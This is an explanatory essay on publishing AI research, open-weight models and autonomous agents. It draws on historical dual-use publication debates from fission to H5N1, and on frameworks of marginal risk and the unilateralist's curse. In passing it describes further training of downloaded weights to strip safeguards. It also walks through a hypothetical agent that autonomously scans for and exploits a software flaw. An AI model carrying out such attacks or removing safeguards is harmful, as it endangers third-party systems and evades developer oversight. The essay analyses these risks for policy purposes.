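# Publishing AI research and tools, and releasing autonomous agents

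## What exactly is released: a finding, a tool, a model or an agent?

Releasing AI research means making findings, methods, software and trained models available to people outside the group that produced them. Its customs come from science and programming. Scientists publish their methods with their results so that others can repeat the work, and programmers post source code under licences that let others run, change and share it. Both groups have long had to deal with dual-use work, which can serve beneficial or harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives healthcare and energy as examples of beneficial uses, and biological and chemical weapons as examples of harmful ones.

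These customs developed around findings and tools. A tool here means software that does a bounded job when a person directs it and then stops. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little or no human direction. Companies began to market agents widely at the end of 2024, and programmers now publish them much as they publish anything else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments, describes the agent OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Whether the old customs suit agents depends first on what the recipient receives in a release and how much work they still have to do.

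### What the recipient still has to supply

Someone who receives only a finding must supply nearly everything else, including the skill to understand it, the labour of turning it into something usable, the equipment, and every decision about what to do with it. With a published method, they don't have to invent the procedure, but they still have to do the work. A tool replaces much of the skill and labour, though its user still chooses when to run it and on what, and has to interpret the result.

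Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Training is the most expensive part, so a recipient of weights avoids most of the cost, but running the model can still be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated what it cost in early 2025 to run two of the strongest open models on one's own hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity, and DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of processors. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning system (trained to imitate it) could run on a personal computer. In every case, the model turns inputs into outputs, and somebody still has to ask the question and act on the answer.

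A scaffold is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It often takes little computing power to run because it contains no model. The recipient can connect it to downloaded weights or to a model that a company hosts, and the hosted option requires no special hardware. In early 2025, according to the same paper, hosted access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $15 per million output tokens.

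A complete agent is a scaffold connected to a working model. The recipient only has to state a goal, grant permissions such as passwords and accounts, and pay the running costs. The agent supplies much of the skill and labour and makes many of the small decisions that a tool leaves to its user.

The number of files in a release is a poor guide to how much help it gives. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability, which is whether the developer has released a component, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. They divide access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. A university laboratory may be unable to use an enormous model that anyone may download. A good chat window, however, lets people who have never written a line of code use a closed model, including people with bad intentions and few computer skills.

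### Open-source, open-weight and the degrees between

Newspapers and companies often use "open-source" for any model that people can download. The stricter usage comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software and has written one for AI. Under version 1.0 of that definition, an open-source AI system is one that anybody may use for any purpose, study, modify and share. To make those freedoms real, the developer must provide three components:

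- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code for training and running the system
- information about the training data detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system

The data themselves may stay private where the developer cannot lawfully share them, but the description may not.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, which is a much lower standard than the one for open-source AI. Most of the well-known models called "open" meet only the lower standard. In a presentation on the definition of open-source AI, OSPO Alliance (2025) listed Llama, Mixtral and Granite as models that do not comply, and Pythia and OLMo among the examples that do. A model can be both open-weight and open-source.

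Nobody can reproduce the model without the missing data and code, which matters a great deal to scientists but much less to people worried about misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model. Anyone who has them can train them further on new data to weaken or remove the safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They can also copy the files indefinitely, so the developer cannot recall them. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

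There are several intermediate positions between secrecy and full openness. Most later discussion of them goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sorted the AI systems that companies and research groups had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels.

At the closed end, outsiders cannot access any part of the system and may not know that it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen but kept it closed. Next comes gradual or staged release, in steps with time between them to look for harm; OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Hosted access lets people type requests into a model on the developer's own servers, as users of the image generator Midjourney do. Access through a cloud service or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) lets programmers build on the model and sometimes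 train it further, while the developer can still monitor and limit use. With a downloadable model, outsiders can get the weights, though other parts such as the training data may be withheld. A fully open release makes every part available, and Solaiman's examples include the language models GPT-J and BLOOM.

The closer a system is to the open end of the gradient, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, and the less its developer can control what they do. Staged release fits the gradient awkwardly because it describes a timetable rather than a degree of access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today. "Open-source" release generally refers to the last two levels of the gradient, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023).

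Some advocates of open source object to treating openness as a matter of degree. OpenForum Europe says in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that "Open Source is not a gradient, it is a binary." On this view, people either have the freedom to use, study, modify and distribute the system or they do not. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because whether a licence grants certain freedoms is a yes-or-no question, while how much of a system outsiders can access is a matter of degree. Anyone weighing a release needs to consider both questions.

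The gradient has a different limit for agents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still takes it as a starting point, and notes that the gradient and two related proposals all concern decisions a developer makes about its own interface. All three describe who can reach a system, but they were not designed to describe what it will do by itself once someone has reached it. An agent can also occupy two positions on the gradient at once, as when a fully open scaffold calls a model that only its developer has a copy of.

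### Publishing an agent and launching one

Publishing an agent means making its code, its weights or both available for others to run. Launching an agent means setting it running where it can affect people and systems other than its operator's own. Either can happen without the other, as when a company launches an agent but keeps its code and weights private.

The standard terms make a similar but slightly different distinction. Bengio and colleagues define model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or integrate, and deployment as putting an AI system into operational use. Deployment covers both a chatbot that answers questions on a website and an agent that sends emails to strangers. Launching is narrower and covers only cases like the agent.

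Launching an agent and publishing one differ in who can turn the agent off. An operator who launches an agent can normally turn it off, at least while it stays on machines the operator controls. A publisher can't turn off the copies other people have downloaded. Each of those people can turn off their own copy, but might choose not to.

Released agents vary widely in how much they do alone, and people use the word "agent" in different ways. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it applied to everything from systems that give one response to one prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. They define agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning software that can plan for a situation whose course nobody can fully predict. They set out five levels,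 based on how much of the program's course the model controls. The table combines their version with the slightly fuller wording in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025).

| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Every step |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What the paths are and how each one works |
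| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the inputs | Which functions exist and when the program calls one |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The request and the broad functions |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems at the highest level of autonomy. That level is easier to reach than its name suggests, because a system only has to write and execute its own code.

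*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) offers a second scale, which classifies agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. Devin, a commercial coding agent, seems to reach Mitchell's highest level because it writes and runs code, but Feng and colleagues place it at the approver level, one below their highest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, includes one that defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and it reports that no agent in operation is fully autonomous.

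A claim that an agent is or isn't "fully autonomous" therefore means little until the speaker names the scale. The distinction also matters for release decisions, because the publisher writes the code and so largely determines what the model can decide, while the person who runs the agent largely determines how closely anyone watches it. Even if the publisher ships an agent that asks permission before every risky step, a recipient who has the code can remove that requirement.

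### One software flaw, from paper to running agent

Suppose a researcher discovers that a widely used mail server mishandles a certain kind of message, and that a sender who knows this can take control of the machine.

She writes a paper describing the flaw. A reader who wants to exploit it must understand the description, write a program, find a machine running the server, decide to attack it, and work out what went wrong when the first attempt fails. Most tempted readers will stop before they finish. The server's developers also read the paper and write a patch.

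Then somebody publishes a demonstration, a short program that triggers the flaw on a test machine. An attacker no longer has to write that program and needs much less skill, but still has to decide whom to attack.

Next, a group of programmers adds the demonstration to a testing toolkit. Penetration testers, whom organisations authorise to attack their systems to find weak points before others do, use such toolkits every day. A beginner can now select the flaw from a menu, but a person still has to enter the address of a particular machine and start the attack. If the attack fails, the toolkit stops and waits. Each release so far has made harm easier to do, but a person has still chosen the victim of every attack.

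A developer then connects the toolkit to a model and a scaffold, and publishes the resulting agent. Its operator types in a goal, such as getting into a certain company's network. The agent surveys the machines, picks a flaw to try, reads the error message and tries another. After that first instruction, no person has to choose the flaw, the order of attack or the response to failure. The agent may not need the researcher's paper, since it can look for flaws that nobody has described. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Withholding a paper therefore protects less when an agent can rediscover what it contains.

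The operator still chooses the company and starts the run, and may insist on approving each attack, which engineers call having a human in the loop. This check is only as good as the operator's attention, and someone who approves two hundred requests in an afternoon is not considering each one. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of agents that ask permission.

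Finally, someone launches the agent with a standing instruction to find and enter machines that have the flaw, and leaves it running. No person now chooses the individual victims, which was the last important decision left to people. The attacks also continue until somebody intervenes, whereas attacks made with a toolkit stop when its user goes home.

An agent can attack the wrong machines even if its operator isn't malicious. If a tester means to check only her employer's machines but specifies their boundaries incorrectly, the agent she launches can attack someone else's. With the correct boundaries, the same agent could search the company's network every night and report each weakness before a criminal found it.

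### Which arguments are at stake

An argument for openness that works for tools fails for agents if the change makes one of its premises false. If the premises remain true but openness has smaller benefits or greater drawbacks, the argument is only weaker.

A published toolkit harms nobody until a person decides to use it against someone, and each new victim requires another such decision. An agent left running can harm people without anyone deciding to target them. An agent that has been published but not launched does nothing until someone starts it, but that single decision may take the place of thousands of decisions about targets.

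One argument for publication is that it lets defenders study what attackers will use. This also applies to agents, because defenders can read an agent's code as readily as a toolkit's. However, the time they have between reading the code and facing an attack may be different.

We should therefore ask whether each argument for openness depends on a person having to act on what is published before it has any effect. If it does, we should also ask whether the argument fails for agents or is only weaker, and whether the answer is the same for publishing an agent as for launching one.

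## Why do scientists publish by default, and when have they held back?

The best-known account of scientific openness is a 1942 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, which described four norms that scientists hold one another to. Three are that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, put the truth ahead of personal gain, and doubt a claim until the evidence is in. The fourth, which Merton called communism and later writers usually call communalism, is that findings belong to everyone. Merton reasoned that because every scientist builds on earlier work, a discoverer has no right to keep a discovery and can claim only recognition for it.

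Merton therefore considered secrecy a fault even when the motive was innocent. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist who left much of his work on electricity unpublished. Merton respected Cavendish's talent but thought his modesty misplaced. Cavendish had found the relations we now call Coulomb's law and Ohm's law, and others had to rediscover them. Physicists learned the extent of his work only when James Clerk Maxwell edited his papers in 1879.

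Scientists often break Merton's norm, and practical reasons probably do as much as the norm to keep them publishing. One is that others can't check a result by repeating the experiment if the method stays private. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and within months most physicists had concluded that the effect wasn't real.

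Another reason is credit, which goes to whoever publishes first. Seventeenth-century researchers sometimes tried to get the credit without giving away the finding. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and revealed the solution two years later. Publishing in a journal worked better, because the date on a paper secures the author's claim and everyone else can use the result immediately. The same system makes it hard for scientists to agree to wait, because whoever breaks the agreement gets the credit.

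Some programmers believe that people should be free to run software for any purpose. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement in the 1980s, lists this first among a user's freedoms. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software similarly forbids licences from excluding any field of activity. Stallman defends the principle even for terrible purposes. He argues that a licence condition against torture would not stop torture, because states enforce licences, and a state that tortures people will ignore the condition. He also thinks that a program's author should not have power over what its users do with it.

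This principle is narrower than Merton's in one respect. It governs only the terms on which programmers release software, so a programmer who keeps a program private violates no one's freedom. It also relies on a division of labour that checking a result or getting credit for it does not require: the author supplies the program, the user decides what to do with it, and the law deals with users who do wrong.

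### Fission, 1939 to 1946

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February, without any government asking him to, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to look for those neutrons too. Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to discuss the matter privately and to publish nothing if they found the neutrons.

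On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn observed the neutrons at Columbia University. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the result, but Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question, wanted to publish, though he said he would accept the majority's decision. Within a day or two of this discussion, they learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi then saw no point in withholding theirs.

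Szilard and his allies tried again in early April with a broader proposal, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish. He had good reasons, since another American laboratory had already reported related results and he had no assurance that everyone else would comply. His group also wanted to be first. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. That same month Paul Harteck, a physicist in Hamburg, and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the military promise of the new physics, and British physicists approached their own government. The French papers probably hastened these approaches, but it is hard to say by how much. By the end of the year physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission.

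According to the historian Spencer Weart, the physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year after the first concerted attempt. The French team stopped publishing around September 1939, when war broke out, one member recalled in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview. In October they left a sealed envelope with the French Academy of Sciences so that they could later prove what they had known.

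In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether he should withhold a paper on a second route to atomic energy. Szilard urged him to wait. Soon afterwards two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related discovery, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee that could ask authors to delay publication. The editors recorded when each paper arrived, so authors who waited did not lose the credit. In 1946 *Physical Review* printed the paper reporting the discovery of plutonium, with its 1941 date of receipt.

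The strongest claim that this secrecy did some good concerns graphite. Fermi found in 1940 that pure graphite would work in a reactor and, at Szilard's insistence, did not publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought and concluded that it would not work. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never got a reactor running. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, believed that Fermi's paper would have exposed the mistake. Some historians disagree, because German officials seem to have known that purer graphite might work and rejected it as too expensive.

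In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He inferred from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza virus

Biologists faced the same problem much later, with no war to settle it. In Canberra, Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were looking for a way to control mouse plagues. They altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice, hoping to make the animals infertile. Instead, the altered virus killed them, including many that the researchers had vaccinated. The obvious worry was that somebody might alter smallpox in a similar way.

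The researchers and their institutions debated whether to publish and consulted Australian officials before the *Journal of Virology* printed the paper in February 2001. The researchers' defenders pointed out that earlier papers had suggested such a result was possible, and that governments relying on smallpox vaccine needed to know it might fail. Other scientists later reported treatments that protected mice from a similar virus.

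As far as anyone outside government knows, the case affected institutions more than weapons. In 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they might sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefit. The next year a committee of the US National Academies, led by the biologist Gerald Fink, listed kinds of experiment that deserved review beforehand and called for a national advisory board. The government created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

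The new board got its first hard case in 2005. Terrence Tumpey of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, working with Jeffery Taubenberger and others, had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Shortly before *Science* and *Nature* were due to publish papers on the virus and its genes, the US health secretary asked the board to review the work. The board voted unanimously for publication, reasoning that the findings would help scientists recognise and treat dangerous strains.

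Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted no, unless the government classified it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome was extremely foolish, and likened it to publishing the design of a weapon. Later research suggested that the virus was somewhat less threatening than they feared. In 2010 scientists reported that vaccine against the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice from the 1918 virus, which suggests that many people now have some immunity to it.

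### The two H5N1 papers

In 2011 the board recommended restraint for the first time. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team studying whether the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and both produced viruses that spread this way between ferrets. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

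In December the board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors said they would consider redaction if the government found a way to get the full papers to people who needed them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year.

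Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. The World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva in February, mostly influenza specialists, and they favoured full publication after a delay. They could not settle who would hold the unredacted papers, who would qualify to read them, or how readers would keep them secret. Selective sharing also raised a question of fairness, because countries with outbreaks supplied the virus samples on which this research depends. Fouchier's virus came from Indonesia. American officials found that export-control and freedom-of-information laws complicated any plan to limit distribution.

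The board met again at the end of March to consider both revised papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the information might help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier had also made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the government that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting.

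*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he obtained, under protest, the export licence that the Dutch government required. The board seems never to have had a chance to keep the information private. By the time it first met to discuss the papers, co-authors, reviewers and editors had the manuscripts, and a conference audience knew that the experiment could be done.

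### Horsepox

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox isn't known to threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, which is officially kept in only two laboratories. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the result in 2016, and newspapers reported it in 2017.

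*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own committee on dual-use research approved it. Evans argued that governments had to accept that such a synthesis was possible and plan for it. Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz replied that people already knew it was possible in principle, that the claimed benefit for vaccines was small, and that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate. American rules on dual-use research did not apply, because the work took place in Canada with private money and horsepox was not on the list of agents that triggered a review.

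### Late decisions and single refusals

In all four biological cases, outsiders considered the danger only after the virus existed. They could still argue about the paper's wording, but by then the scientists had spent years on the work and their careers depended on publishing it. Asking someone to give up a finished paper is much harder than asking them not to start. Szilard began asking for secrecy earlier, before anyone had measured the neutrons, so there were eventually results to keep secret. But the other physicists didn't agree with him until the war gave them a reason to.

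Restraint also fails if even one person decides to publish. Joliot's refusal to hold back made Fermi's silence pointless, and the horsepox paper was published after two rejections. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg later named this problem the unilateralist's curse. American physicists avoided it in 1940 because a few editors controlled nearly every outlet that mattered and authors could keep their claim to priority. Editors have less control today because scientists can post a rejected paper online within hours.

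The results are also very hard to judge afterwards. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the mousepox, influenza or horsepox papers, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because such attacks are rare and the oldest of the papers is only 25 years old. The effects of withholding are no easier to judge. Historians disagree about whether Fermi's silence on graphite changed anything, even with the German records open.

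### US policy in late 2026

The American government now intervenes mostly before scientists do the research, and much less when they publish it. It made this change mainly because of the problem of timing, but also because keeping a paper secret doesn't protect anyone from a virus that escapes from the laboratory. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government paused funding for some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and resumed it in 2017 with a new system of review.

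The United States Government (2026) replaced that approach on 20 July 2026 with a policy for stopping high-risk research in the life sciences. The government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the protection vaccines give, and recreating an extinct agent. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and longtime critic of such work, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven appeared in the Fink report. He reads the policy as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and on reviving the 1918 virus. The Dispatch explained that researchers could still get permission to work on extinct viruses under the 2024 policy.

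Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes can get federal money only after a single independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. Scientists who get a prohibited result by accident, as Jackson and Ramshaw did, must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and their institutions can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules.

The government has largely left publication to the journals, which "should consider" procedures for reviewing papers on potentially dangerous work. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Institutions have a firmer duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The definition of serious harm can include an "information hazard", meaning danger from the information itself. Purely computational work is exempt, even if it produces software for designing new biological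 agents, unless certain foreign institutions or people take part.

The ban covers only federal money. The government will need new legislation to stop privately funded work, as it acknowledges in the policy and as the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November. An American project with private funding, like the horsepox project, could therefore go ahead at an institution that takes no federal money, although a university that takes federal money would have to report the work. The ban would not have applied to the Australian and Canadian teams.

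Much of the system was still not in place in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already on hold would stay on hold until the agency issued its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to do this in one passage, a deadline that passed on 17 November, and 180 days in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, showed no such requirements from NIH. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, said that 40 projects were on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis.

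Even some people who wanted tighter rules dislike this version. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, and is quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, for *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

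### The best case for publishing

Defenders of publication can point to January 2020, when one scientist's decision to share a virus genome despite an official order probably saved many lives. Early that month, Chinese health authorities ordered laboratories not to publish information about a new coronavirus. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced its genome, and on 11 January his colleague Edward Holmes posted the sequence online with Zhang's agreement. Two days later, researchers at NIH and Moderna had settled the design of their vaccine. If publication had required everyone's agreement, the authorities could have blocked it.

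Selective sharing is difficult mainly because someone has to know in advance who will use the information. Zhang and Holmes did not have to know this when they published the sequence. In the H5N1 case, the people who might have needed the details included veterinarians, vaccine makers and public laboratories in dozens of countries. Any official who drew up a list would have left out someone useful, and adding more people would have made the details less secret. After publication, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew on the two studies to list genetic changes to look for in H5N1 samples. Critics doubt that such lists predict pandemics well, because the same change can have different effects in different strains. If they are right, the list is less useful but probably still has some value.

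Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Bothe's error about graphite survived partly because the physicists who could have corrected it weren't talking to him. That was fortunate in wartime Germany, but a public-health laboratory relying on a mistaken secret result would have the same difficulty finding its error. A government that can suppress dangerous findings can also hide embarrassing ones, and few outsiders could tell the difference.

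The defenders' best answer to the fear of misuse is that a paper is hard to turn into a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts over several years to use botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known deaths. Much of the skill in laboratory biology comes from practicing under people who already have it rather than from reading methods. The few groups skilled enough to use the H5N1 papers could perhaps have done the work without them, while thousands of legitimate scientists could learn something from them.

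This is a strong argument for publishing most findings, but it weakens as readers need to supply less themselves to use them. It is weaker for horsepox, because a company had already made the DNA and the paper showed that a small team could do the rest. It would be weaker still for a release that also provided the skill its users lacked.

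## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Most publications that could help an attacker could also help someone trying to stop one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge which effect is larger. It compares the misuse that a publication makes easier with the misuse that it helps prevent. It leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and faster science, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth releasing.

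### How much each side gains

A publication does little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. It also does little for attackers who never come across it or can't fill in what it leaves out. Even purely defensive work can help attackers, because a description of how a detector works also shows them how to evade it.

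Publication helps attackers of middling ability most, because the most capable may not need what is published and the least capable can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the author releases. Ready-made attack code helps even "script kiddies", people who run attack programs they couldn't have written. A discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made helps nearly every other expert as well. Model weights matter most to people who can't pay to train a model.

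Defenders also gain little from what they already know or can't use. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders learn nothing from a paper warning about it. Otherwise their gain depends on how many more people start working on a fix, whether an effective fix is possible, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Published flaws are much easier to fix in some fields than in others. A software company can often write a patch within weeks that removes a flaw completely, then send it out automatically over the internet. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant sending someone to change the locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed normal practice in his own field. At the extreme,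 a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this when deciding, and ask what they would want everyone in the field to do. If five laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, one of them would achieve nothing by withholding it alone, but all five might achieve a lot by withholding it together.

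### Why the customs of computer security may not suit AI

Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the company that makes it, wait for a patch, and then publish. OpenAI borrowed this custom in 2019, when it described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers could build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat. One of two students who had replicated GPT-2 complained that software researchers usually wait only about a month before publishing.

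Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments rely on facts about software. Software flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well find them without help, and patches are quick, complete and easy to distribute. Much AI misuse instead works by imitating people. In one case, criminals phoned a company using a synthetic copy of its chief executive's voice and tricked it out of money. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch.

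Detection is the usual proposed defense, but it has problems. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect it. When the team removed the articles that Grover's detector caught, the detector did worse on the remaining ones until it had trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter their articles the same way before posting them. A detector for cloned voices would also have to monitor many ordinary telephone calls.

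Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They argue from examples rather than measurements of harm and benefit. Most of their examples involve fake text and speech, so the conclusion is less certain for AI that attacks software, where victims can at least install patches.

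Even there, publishing a program that finds flaws is different from publishing a flaw. A company that reads about a flaw in its product knows what to fix. If it downloads a flaw-finding program, it has to run the program, check the results and fix each flaw, while attackers run the same program on the same product. Who benefits then depends largely on who works faster.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to open-weight models by comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. It attributes many disputes about open-weight models to leaving out this comparison. For example, one group of researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that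 could cause pandemics, and another pointed out that the information was already on the internet. Both were right, but neither finding shows how much harm the models add.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse, and work through two cases.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
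| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and one good flaw is enough | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; a single Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Users can tune a model to depict a chosen person, and have done clear harm |
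| Ease of defending | Models also help defenders find flaws and understand malware | The models run on a laptop or phone; platforms can still remove purpose-built versions and the images |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | People will go on misusing existing models, whatever protections later ones have |

They judge the marginal risk to be low for finding flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed all the steps. They add that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but it does mean that none of the six, taken alone, shows that open models have increased the risk.

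The judgement about software flaws is more than two years old and applied to the models of early 2024. It rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Since then models have found far more flaws in some critical software, as the Singapore Consensus reported. That doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gained more, but an assessor would have to repeat the fourth and fifth steps.

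Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If the baseline includes what people can already do with every earlier open model, a developer can always find that the next one adds only a little, even though ten such releases might together add a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this problem by asking about the whole field, and an assessor can get a similar result by comparing the release with a world in which nobody publishes models that strong.

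### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far applies to a single developer who correctly weighs whether to publish. In practice, several groups may be able to release much the same thing, and all of them can make mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes a bad release likely even if every group is well-meaning and fairly careful.

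Suppose a release would do more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates the release's value, with some random error, and releases if the estimate is above zero. Let p be the chance that any one group wrongly puts the value above zero. If the groups' errors are independent, the chance that none of them releases is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 10 per cent and five groups, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 groups it is 88 per cent. It rises without any group becoming more reckless, because the most optimistic group makes the decision, and that group is likely to be more optimistic when there are more groups.

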